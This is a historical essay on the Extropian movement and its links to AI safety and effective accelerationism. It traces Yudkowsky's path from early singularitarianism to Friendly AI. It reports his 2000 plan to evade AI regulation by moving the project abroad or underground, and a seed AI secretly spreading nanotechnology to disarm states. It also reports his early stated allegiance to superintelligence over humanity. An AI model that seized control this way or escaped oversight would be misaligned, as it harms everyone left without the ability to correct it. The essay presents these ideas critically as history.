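# The shared Extropian ancestry of AI safety and effective accelerationism

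## AI safety, effective accelerationism and the movement before them

The Extropians were a small movement of libertarian technology enthusiasts that formed in California in the late 1980s around a magazine called *Extropy*. They were transhumanists, who believed that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Their institute closed in 2006, but artificial intelligence has revived interest in them. Several founders of the field of AI safety spent part of the 1990s arguing on the Extropians' mailing list. Much of what effective accelerationism now promotes, including its faith in markets and its impatience with regulators, also appears in Extropian documents from thirty years ago. It is less obvious than the common story suggests whether these two opposing groups both descend from the Extropians, and in what sense.

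AI safety is the research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Its members disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first organisations to work on the problem, thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and he wants governments to stop its development. This view is called AI doom, and its opponents call those who hold it "doomers". The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worry about AI catastrophe to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, have since backed it publicly. In late 2026 AI safety is an established field with teams inside the leading AI companies, so many of its researchers work for the companies whose products they worry about. Its members disagree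 most sharply over whether to slow AI down.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that advocates developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. It started online in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first posted as "Beff Jezos", and its most prominent sympathiser is the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters see growth in intelligence and energy use as good, distrust central control of research, and think that fear of AI does harm by delaying cures and prosperity. The movement has no membership roll or governing body, so its strength is hard to measure. In late 2026, some technology investors and people in the US government share its opposition to pauses in AI development, though many of them do not use the name.

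Both camps use terms that the Extropians were already using. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a post to the Extropian list, defined superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, as "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry. The singularity is the transformation that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the clearest early statement of the mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The novelist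 and mathematician Vernor Vinge made the idea famous, and in 1993 he predicted that it would happen within thirty years. Transhumanists have never agreed on whether the change would be sudden, or would come at all. A posthuman is a being that has changed itself, or been designed, to have abilities so far beyond those of present humans that it no longer counts as human.

### The magazine, the Institute and the mailing list

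Max More and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. More had studied philosophy and political economy at Oxford before moving to California. Bell coined the title word as an opposite to entropy, which in physics measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. Extropy stood for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, and More (2004) stated in *Principles of Extropy* that he meant it only as a metaphor.

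The first subtitle of the magazine *Extropy* was "Vaccine for Future Shock". The term "future shock" comes from Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller, which treated rapid change as a cause of something like an illness, as Pilsch (2017) recounts in *Transhumanism*. The Extropians, by contrast, intended to enjoy rapid change. Reboil's index of the magazine lists 17 issues up to 1996. The second issue already included a column of nanotechnology news and More's review of *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's book about machines that outgrow their makers, so the magazine took up the question of what comes after human intelligence almost from the start. In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later became one of the best-known builders of AGI, says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Goertzel was critical of the movement, and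 saw its originality in how it combined radical optimism about technology with libertarian politics. The sociologist James Hughes used that judgement as the starting point for his own account in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*.

Extropianism was also a way of life, at least for its core members. Max More, formerly Max O'Connor, chose his new surname as a constant reminder to improve. The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians had T-shirts, a special handshake, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a member whose name was spelled "Simon! D Levy". The article's tone is amused throughout, which readers should probably allow for.

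The Extropy Institute gave the movement an organisation. Bostrom dates the Institute to 1992, and More was signing documents as its executive director by August of that year. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, credits it with starting the mailing list a year earlier, in 1991, so the group was presumably active before it was formally an institute. It held conferences from 1994 and launched a website in 1996. An online summit in 2004 led to More's Proactionary Principle, a rule for judging new technologies that presumes the freedom to innovate. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce had founded a rival, the World Transhumanist Association, to take in transhumanists of all political views and to free the subject from what some critics saw as cultishness. After the Institute closed in 2006, the Association, renamed Humanity+, became the movement's central body.

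Bostrom thought the Extropian mailing list was perhaps the most important thing the Institute did. He recalled that the posts varied in quality, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print on future technologies. He added that the list also drew people who liked the ideas and "were not necessarily joiners". Someone could therefore spend years on the list without being an Extropian.

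### Who was on the list

Popular accounts of Extropianism tend to name famous members liberally. Goertzel, for instance, counted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, among the well-known names behind the movement, along with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The list is reasonable as an account of who influenced the movement, since books by Drexler and Kelly were on More's reading lists, but whether all four took part needs checking.

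In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea of the singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone he invited, including Minsky, Drexler, Kelly, Good and the physicist Freeman Dyson, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The list shows whom Hanson wanted to hear from, but not who answered or who belonged to the movement, so it can be misread as a membership list. Regulars on the movement's mailing list could be quite obscure. In August 2002 the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg mapped who replied to whom there. According to *List sociograms* (Sandberg 2002), the people at the centre on the sample day were Samantha, Spudboy, Mike Lorrey, Charles Hixon and Brian D Williams, who were having a "somewhat heated exchange".

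The people who matter later in this history mostly pass the test of a dated post.

Yudkowsky was on the list by 22 November 1996, when he was seventeen. That day he posted *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996), an exchange with Tim Freeman about whether humanity's interim goal should be to reach the singularity as soon as possible. Freeman thought it should not. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, was replying to Yudkowsky within days. In a post of 30 November, Finney (1996) told the newcomer that the term "Singularity" came from a Vinge novel. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued in October 1997 that the word "transhumanism" must keep its reference to technology, because otherwise it would include every religious believer in an afterlife. In a post of December 1998, he opposed letting a "selfish superintelligence"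 destroy human life because "we want to survive".

In September 1997, the cryptographer Wei Dai replied to Sandberg's argument that technology must eventually level off because the laws of physics limit it (Dai 1997). In February 1998, Hanson took up Dai's question about why nobody can sell shares in their own future income, in *human capital market* (Hanson 1998). Dai later moved from the Extropian movement into AI safety. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he wrote on the Extropian list from 1997 to 2003; on SL4, a list Yudkowsky set up for discussing the singularity, from 2002 to 2008; and from 2009 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, where much of the early thinking about AI safety took place.

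Natasha Vita-More, an artist, was president of the Institute when Bostrom wrote his history in 2005, so her place in the movement does not depend on the list. She was probably also one of the list's most frequent posters. The *Transhumanist FAQ* gives her earlier name as Nancie Clark, and the top poster in the list statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another mailing list used an address beginning "nancc". Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer and former physicist, has long contributed to extropy-chat, the list that succeeded the original one. That makes him a veteran of the movement, but it does not by itself place him in the debates of the 1990s.

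The public archive of the Extropians mailing list, which Dai mirrored after a discussion under the LessWrong post *AI Risk & Opportunity*, runs from 1996 to 2003. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors, but the list's first five years are missing. The archive can therefore confirm that a person took part after 1996, but not that someone was absent before then. In June 1999 another member, Harvey Newstrom, told Yudkowsky that the list had begun as a service for paying members, who could not copy posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999) was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. His email signature in the same post included the phrases "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

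### The Extropian Principles

More wrote the first version of the Extropian Principles in 1990 and revised them for over a decade. They were the nearest thing the movement had to a creed. Through most of the 1990s there were five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Their initials spell BEST DO IT SO. A text from August 1992, which survives in a truncated repost by the Lifeboat Foundation, already has four of the five names. The fullest early statement is version 2.6, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), which More posted in July 1996 for newer subscribers.

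In September 1998, More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked the list to comment on a draft with seven principles and a style he had toned down to feel "more sober". The draft dropped the acronym. When a member regretted this, More replied that the content was more important. At the end of the final text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) acknowledged comments from several people, including "Nicholas Bostrom".

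The first principle, boundless expansion, called for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and expansion into the universe "without end". The 1992 list also included "personal power", which was gone by 1996. In version 2.6, More used this principle to accuse environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe and issuing irresponsible predictions of doom. In 1998 he renamed it perpetual progress and replaced the accusation with a promise to steer between complacency and recklessness. Both versions included the ambition to "sustain and quicken" the evolution of intelligence.

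Self-transformation was the principle that Extropians should improve themselves morally, intellectually and physically, through effort, mental training, drugs and implants. In version 2.6 it covered critical thinking, the conquest of death, uploading (moving a personality from the brain into a better body) and the right to experiment on oneself without the state's permission. For version 3.0, More divided it up. Independence of judgement became the new principle of self-direction, and reason and openness to criticism became rational thinking. He dropped uploading and the reference to the state, but kept the resistance to people who impose their own judgements of safety on others.

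Dynamic optimism, a positive and active attitude that is supposed to make good outcomes likelier, became practical optimism. A more telling change is that version 3.0 dropped a sentence from this principle, which in version 2.6 had said that accelerating progress was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a Singularity. Max More gave no reason, but he was among the sceptics in the debate that Hanson organised that same September. In a message quoted by Finney (1998), Hanson reported that he and More both disputed Vinge's timing. More, the movement's founder, was therefore less enthusiastic about the singularity than the teenager who had been writing to the list about it since 1996.

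The principle of intelligent technology changed least. It treats technology as the means of exceeding natural limits, and both versions list artificial intelligence among the fields that will speed up the transformation. Both also expect people to join with their machines in a "posthuman synthesis". More envisioned humans becoming something greater, not machines replacing them. The 1998 version added a disclaimer that Extropians do not pursue technological advance for its own sake.

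The politics changed most. Spontaneous order, a term from free-market economics, means order that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone designing it. In version 2.6, More identified it with the free market and looked forward to a society that had evolved beyond "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy". The September draft of version 3.0 still included spontaneous order, but by 21 October More had replaced it with open society, a principle that favours free speech, the rule of law and dispersed power, and treats no economic system as an end in itself. Bostrom read this as More distancing himself from libertarianism, and the texts partly support that reading. But More kept the passage rejecting control by "self-proclaimed experts", adding only the word "coercive", so the later version offers no more support for regulating AI than the earlier one.

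### More's definition of transhumanism

The word "transhumanism" is older than the Extropians. The biologist Julian Huxley used it in 1957 for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". More, who coined the word independently, did not require that people remain human. In a 1990 essay, which he quoted again in 2013, he applied it to any outlook on life that seeks the "continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond the human form and its limits through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values".

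More's definition includes the word "acceleration", thirty-two years before anyone founded a movement on it. The connection is easy to overstate, because More wanted to accelerate the evolution of intelligent life, which includes people who enhance themselves, and he attached a condition about values. But the definition does not specify how much weight that condition should carry. A reader who cares most about speed can treat acceleration as the goal and largely ignore the condition. Someone who thinks that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would end the evolution of intelligent life, or strip it of everything worthwhile, will put the condition first.

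### What the Principles leave out

More wrote in version 3.0 of the Principles that the document "deliberately does not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions", so it would be unfair to blame him for not including a policy on AI. A more serious problem is that the Principles' rules for handling risk stop working when a single experiment could kill everyone.

Extropians claimed a right to experiment, by which they meant judging risks for themselves and accepting responsibility for the outcome. That is a reasonable rule for someone who tries an untested drug, because the person who chooses also bears the consequences. It gives no guidance for a laboratory whose mistake would harm people who had never heard of it. More's picture of social progress, in which many groups try many things at once and everyone learns from the failures, has much the same limit. He recommended this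 approach because complex systems produce unintended consequences, but it works only if someone survives the failures to learn from them.

Consent looks more promising, but More's commitments conflict when a technology endangers the whole species. He describes an open society as one that allows all ideas to be tried "with the consent of those involved". Such a technology involves everybody, so on a strict reading any one person could veto it. Yet More also promised to resist coercion by people who impose their judgements of safety, and a veto over other people's research would be coercion of that kind. He does not settle which commitment gives way. His passage on intelligent technology does not help either, since each side of the present dispute could quote half of the sentence in which he favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and then promises to "neither stifle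 evolutionary advancement nor cringe before the unfamiliar".

In 2013, More defended transhumanists by arguing that they had never wholly ignored risk. He said they stressed the positive in the early days because they were arguing against a culture that found their technologies implausible, and that there was more room to discuss the dangers once more people took the technologies seriously. Some evidence supports this. A description of the magazine that accompanies issue 10 of *Extropy* (1993) mentions "potential unwanted side-effects" of new technologies. Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which explores the hazards of nanotechnology as well as its promise, was among the ten books that More told newcomers to read first. The Extropians therefore knew that technology could be dangerous, but they had not agreed on who had the right to stop whom, and the members who later split over superintelligence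 had to find an answer for themselves.

### What "ancestry" can mean

To say that a movement has Extropian ancestry can mean at least four things, and they are not equally easy to prove.

Extropian ancestry can mean that the same people belonged to both the Extropian movement and a later one. The Extropian mailing list archive is good evidence of this for AI safety, since it contains dated posts by Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Dai. But shared membership proves only that people were in contact, not that they agreed. Hanson was also on the list, and he became one of the most persistent critics of Yudkowsky's forecasts.

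Shared ancestry can mean that later authors cite Extropian texts. A citation shows that an author knew the earlier work, but the date of the citation matters, because members of a young movement looking for respectable forebears may discover them only after forming their views.

Shared ancestry can also mean a shared doctrine, but two movements may hold the same doctrine because both took it from an earlier source. More's 1998 reading list includes Friedrich Hayek on liberty and Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers on how order arises from chaos. Someone who took the idea of spontaneous order directly from Hayek in 2022 did not inherit it from More, even if the two now sound alike. A shared doctrine is better evidence of ancestry when it is unusual, when it keeps the same odd details in both movements, and when someone can show how it passed from one to the other.

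The remaining possibility is that the movements are similar without any line of descent. Optimism, a dislike of regulators and slogans about going upward are common enough in Silicon Valley that two groups could arrive at them independently. This objection is stronger against effective accelerationism than against AI safety, because Verdon was a small child when the Principles went out to the list in 1996. Any descent from the Extropians to effective accelerationism must therefore have come through texts, doctrines or older people who passed them on.

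## The first singularitarians and the wish for speed, 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but as a teenager on the Extropian list he wanted to build it as fast as possible. At twenty he published a plan that included ways to get around any government that objected. He was in effect an accelerationist two decades before effective accelerationism began. By 2000 his main reason for hurrying was safety, because he expected another technology to kill everyone if AI did not arrive first.

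### The debate over Vinge's singularity

The debate Hanson organised in September 1998 shows how far Yudkowsky stood from the older Extropians. It concerned Vinge's claims about how soon and how abruptly the singularity would come. *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. It might take a month or two, or even a day or two, because smarter minds would need less time for each further improvement. He also thought nobody could know what would follow, since posthumans would be as far above people as people are above goldfish.

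Yudkowsky briefly argued that change would be abrupt in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. If AIs running on those computers take over the research, they think twice as fast after the first two-year doubling, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, when the speed would in theory become infinite. Yudkowsky said he had speculated about this infinity only "half-seriously".

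In 1998 Hanson objected to the assumption that every doubling is equally hard. People usually make the easiest improvements first. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, researchers who had become twice as fast would still need two years for the next one, and progress would continue at its old rate. Hanson pointed out that IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and that computers had made engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He also rejected the comparison with goldfish. Unlike goldfish, people can think abstractly, so someone could explain a more capable mind to them, at least in outline.

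More was sure that human-level AI would eventually come, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists have not found a way to a higher level, so it was unclear why an AI should manage it merely by thinking faster. Even a real superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", most likely through people and machines joining together.

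Finney had raised related doubts in November 1996, when Yudkowsky proposed a pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney replied that engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next, and that this feedback loop had produced ordinary exponential growth. He added that if everyone thought ten times as fast, ten times as much would happen in a calendar year, but no more in a year as people experienced it. He also thought Yudkowsky was far too confident about the date, because AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s.

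Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without superintelligence, so the sceptics were right about his timing. They had not denied that it was possible, but had disputed how fast the change would happen. The pace matters because people can notice and correct mistakes over decades, which is how More thought societies should learn, but they would have no time to correct the builders' mistakes if the change took a weekend.

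In 1998, Yudkowsky went further than Vinge. He thought the final stage could take a fraction of a second and could start from a program far less intelligent than a person. He refused to forecast a date because, he said, the singularity would come when people made it, but he had T-shirts with the target "Singularity 2005".

### Loyalty to the singularity

Yudkowsky also argued in the debate that the singularity was good. He reasoned that people do not know what the ultimate good is, and that a more intelligent being would be better at working it out, more likely to act on it and better able to bring it about. Creating such beings was therefore the best interim goal, whatever the final goal turned out to be. He had reached this conclusion by 18 November 1996, when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he said the essay included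 the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He accepted that the outcome he argued for might be bad for humans. In 1998 he wrote that if superintelligences exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that any victim who could become a superintelligence would agree. He warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and that if it came to "Us or Them" he would side with the superintelligences. *Wired* quoted the warning in 2001.

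Yudkowsky recognized that the argument depended on moral questions having true answers that intelligence can discover. He conceded that if human values are only products of evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong". He went ahead anyway, partly because he thought giving an AI fixed goals was more dangerous. An AI ordered to serve humans might come to interpret "humans" as robots, or "serve" as exterminate, and would carry on regardless. He preferred an AI that supported all its goals by logic, because he expected that if the logic failed, its provisional goals would collapse and the machine would do nothing.

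In the same debate, Bostrom rejected the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent being would adopt a worthy goal of its own accord. He thought a superintelligence would have the values of its creators, or unintended values if they made a serious mistake. Its sole goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought the only implausible part was that anyone would choose to build it. Bostrom thus stated one of the central arguments of AI safety on the same web page where Yudkowsky declared his loyalty to the machines.

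Finney had found a different problem in 1996. Yudkowsky maintained that reaching the singularity gave life its meaning, but also that nobody could understand life after it. Finney said that if so, nobody could know whether that life would be more meaningful than this one.

### A mailing list for people who wanted results

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted collaborators, and on 5 April he told the Extropians about a new mailing list for singularitarians. In *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he described singularitarians as people interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". He called the Extropian list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list".

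Yudkowsky admired the parent list. At its best, he found it full of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But members had complained repeatedly that it seldom discussed what to do now, that nobody talking there had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. He therefore decided to approve each subscriber to the new list himself. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors, and admitted that he would relax the standard of dedication to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

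The rules excluded any discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle". They also excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, although a member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and referred them back to the Extropian list.

The rule suited this project badly. Its founder had conceded seven months earlier that he might be suicidally wrong about whether the goal was good, and he was now recruiting people to pursue it in a place where they could not debate that question. They could still debate it elsewhere, though, and a working group does have to stop arguing about its purpose at some point.

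### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky first told the singularitarians about his plan in September 1999, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He announced the finished document to the Extropians on New Year's Day in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), adding "Welcome to the millennium." In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he set a target date of 2010 and said 2005 would be better. He was describing how to change the future, which he intended to spend his life doing, and did not think either date was the most likely.

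The plan aimed at a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one team with a realistic budget to write, so he proposed starting with two tools that ordinary programmers would want. One was Flare, a programming language designed so that software could easily read and annotate programs. The other was Aicore, a general reasoning framework to which programmers could add modules for subjects such as cash-flow analysis. Both would be open source, meaning anyone could use, read and change the code.

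Yudkowsky did not want to rely on volunteers, so he planned to create an AI industry next. He estimated that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, and reasoned that companies would adopt an AI that found bugs and made software cheaper. The profits would pay for better AI, and the programs could pool what they learned. Eventually they would understand machine code well enough to optimise their own source code.

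Even then Yudkowsky expected superb optimisation without much creativity. A central research project called Elisson would supply the creativity by turning the best version of Aicore into a true seed AI. If Elisson showed signs that it could surpass human intelligence, its makers would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass the human level quickly and develop advanced nanotechnology within hours or weeks, perhaps in a small basement laboratory. Tiny machines would then multiply in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. At that point, he wrote, the world's 150,000 daily deaths would stop.

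He thought he could start with two programmers, himself included, on about $100,000, provided another $200,000 or so was available to keep the project going for three years. He did not expect Aicore to have many users for at least four years, which he admitted made his 2005 T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

Yudkowsky expected many people to hate the idea. He told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed. He said the project should keep backups in several countries and bear in mind that it might have to move to Australia or even China. It should also be able to switch from public development to anonymous, encrypted contributions, since "we may need to go underground". He had already dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would attract opposition. He hoped legislators might hold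 back if a ban would obviously just send the work abroad, but he did not count on it.

### Outrunning nanotechnology

The hurry came from a fear of nanotechnology in Drexler's strong sense, meaning tiny machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to race for its military uses and then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that had helped to prevent nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He believed that, without intervention, such weapons would eventually destroy the world. One of the discussions that had convinced him took place on the Extropian list, so the movement contributed to his fear as well as his hope.

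He compared technologies by estimating when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought a determined effort could close the ten-year gap between AI and nanotechnology, because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and speed up, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up.

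This rested on simple decision theory, in which an action's value is the sum of the values of its possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. In Yudkowsky's illustration, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the singularity, while for another action the chances are 20% and 45%. He did not work out the result. If the singularity has a value of S, the war has a value of −N and every other future counts as zero, the first action is worth 0.5S − 0.3N and the second is worth 0.45S − 0.2N. The second is better whenever N is more than half of S. Anyone who thinks extinction is about as bad as the singularity is good should therefore accept a lower chance of success in return for a lower chance of disaster.

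This way of thinking generally supports caution, but in 2000 it supported speed because Yudkowsky thought the danger came from outside AI. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all", about what kind of singularity they got, since any kind was better than a dead planet. He advised people who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI, because infighting would delay both and make war more likely. This advice is sound only if AI is safe by default. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would also kill everyone, hurrying to build one replaces one cause of extinction with another, and the same reasoning can support delay.

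The deadline was also wrong. Yudkowsky expected the weapons by about 2010, and nobody has built them. He could not have known that in 2000, but Finney had given him good reason for doubt in 1996 by pointing out that it is very hard to build the first atom-by-atom assembler without already having one.

Yudkowsky proposed to hurry applications of AI that would help an economy adapt, such as education, and to avoid hurrying those that would raise productivity so fast that they caused mass unemployment. He thought that putting AI everywhere before the singularity could be nearly as dangerous as nanotechnology. If nanotechnology did come first, he wanted survival stations in space so that some people would survive the war. Although his manifesto called for speed, much of it was already about avoiding extinction.

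### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and founding it makes him a co-founder of AI safety. Timelines reports that the institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006 stated its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean an AI whose goals are and remain good for people. A charity files its return after the year ends, so the word does not prove that the founders already had this aim in July.

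The Institute was a project to build superintelligence. On 8 April 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that it could now accept tax-deductible donations, and that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". A fuller version, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, appeared on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded. There Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI. By then the Singularity Institute was also studying how to make an AI benevolent and had begun to press the subject on other AI projects.

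After the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete on 1 September 2000. The Institute no longer planned to develop its AI as open source, and it might not need an AI industry, because a private team would design the seed AI. Yudkowsky's stated reason at the time was that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had believed, not that open development was dangerous, as a reader who knows the present debate might assume.

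### How this compares with effective accelerationism

Yudkowsky's views in January 2000 would fit in fairly well among those of effective accelerationism's supporters. He wanted AI as soon as possible, relied on profit and open-source programmers to produce it, and saw regulation as an obstacle. In a passage about technology and jobs, he wrote that "the doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken".

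Yudkowsky in these years and e/acc supporters today agree most closely on regulation. Both have held that governments should not stop AI research, and Yudkowsky was willing to go further than e/acc supporters now need to, since some people in the US government share their opposition to pauses. Both have also counted the lives that would be lost to delay.

But they wanted speed for different reasons. E/acc supporters see growth in intelligence as good and have no date after which they would slow down. Yudkowsky was trying to meet a deadline, and wrote that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020. If someone had convinced him that nanotechnological weapons were a century away, he would have lost his main argument for haste, though the daily deaths and his old interim meaning of life would still have been reasons to hurry.

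Markets and openness mattered less to Yudkowsky than they do to e/acc. He saw them as a way to get enough programmers and computing power, and he gave them up within months when he thought he could manage without them. His plan also ended with a single AI that could disarm every state on Earth, which would be an extreme form of central control.

Some e/acc supporters share Yudkowsky's old willingness to let machines succeed humanity, though others reject it. His reasons were moral, because he believed that smarter minds would know better than people what was good. He had acknowledged that this belief could be false. Someone who values the growth of intelligence for its own sake has less reason to care whether it is true.

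The early Yudkowsky and e/acc supporters differ most over extinction. E/acc supporters tend to think the harm comes from fearing it. Yudkowsky thought the world was heading for extinction, and his first rule for choosing between futures was "Don't toast the planet". He kept that rule after 2000, when he began to think that AI itself might destroy the planet.

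## The turn to Friendly AI, 2000 to 2004

Between 2000 and 2004 Yudkowsky stopped trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and began arguing that nobody, himself included, knew how to build one safely. The evidence comes from what he published at the time and from autobiographical posts he wrote in September 2008 for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. The posts explain his reasons much better, but he wrote them to teach clear thinking, with his younger self as the bad example. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he admitted that he could hardly bear to look back at those years and was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year".

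### Why building it seemed to cost nothing

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his teenage belief that smarter minds would also be morally better to his parents, who told him when he questioned their religion that experience mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When someone later objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought this was plainly false, since nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. He therefore believed that a superintelligence would have "supermorality".

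By 1997 Yudkowsky had turned this into an argument, which he later reconstructed from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has a meaning, people need a superintelligence to find it, a claim he also made in Hanson's debate. If life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so building a superintelligence does no harm.

Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let D be how much better the world would be in that case with a superintelligence than without one. If nothing really matters, building one has no advantage over not building one, so the overall advantage of building is p × D + (1 − p) × 0. This is positive whenever D is positive, however small p is.

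Yudkowsky took D to be positive because he expected a superintelligence to discover what was valuable and then pursue it. The argument fails because a machine could know everything about what people value without having those values as goals. Yudkowsky himself concluded that he had imagined a logic that would compel any mind, and had assumed without noticing that this was what people mean by "right". An online reply to a reader called Tiiba gives a counterexample in which a superintelligence that maximises value is copied, and the copy differs only in reversing every goal before it starts to plan. The copy is just as intelligent but does the opposite.

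The zero in the formula is also wrong. Even if no values bind every mind, people still prefer not to die, so they have reason to prevent a machine from killing them. Yudkowsky noticed this smaller mistake about two years before he accepted the larger one.

His 1999 writings confirm that he held these views at the time. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he described humanity's role as "to become or create our successors". That August he told the Extropian list that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right", and that the first superintelligences should decide whether to replace people or upload them. He would oppose anyone who tried to make human survival an absolute rule. In the same thread, More objected that he wanted to become something better himself, not be superseded by it. By December Yudkowsky was making the more modest claim on the list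 that whatever the AIs did was "probably better than sticking with human minds" until people blew themselves up.

### A fallback in case life was meaningless

Friendly AI began as an attempt to repair the argument about meaning. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he realised in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. He was also uneasy about Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to live. So he began working out how programmers could give an AI a backup morality to use only if it found no true one.

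He later thought that his reasons for starting had hardly mattered. Starting was important, in his view, because it made him consider for the first time how anyone would actually write a morality into a machine, instead of leaving the problem to the machine.

He had given a grander version in 2004, when his memory was fresher. He wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen and had not admitted that the problem existed until he was twenty, which also points to about 2000. But he recalled first asking what would happen if the programmers got the AI's goals wrong. The two accounts are compatible, though the 2008 one is more embarrassing to him, which is some reason to believe it.

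### Creating Friendly AI

The Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which is nearly as long as a book, on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky looked for a design that would keep an AI Friendly however intelligent it became. Because the AI might improve itself far beyond its makers, its safety had to come from its goals. The design could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and the makers had to assume that they could not restrain it by force.

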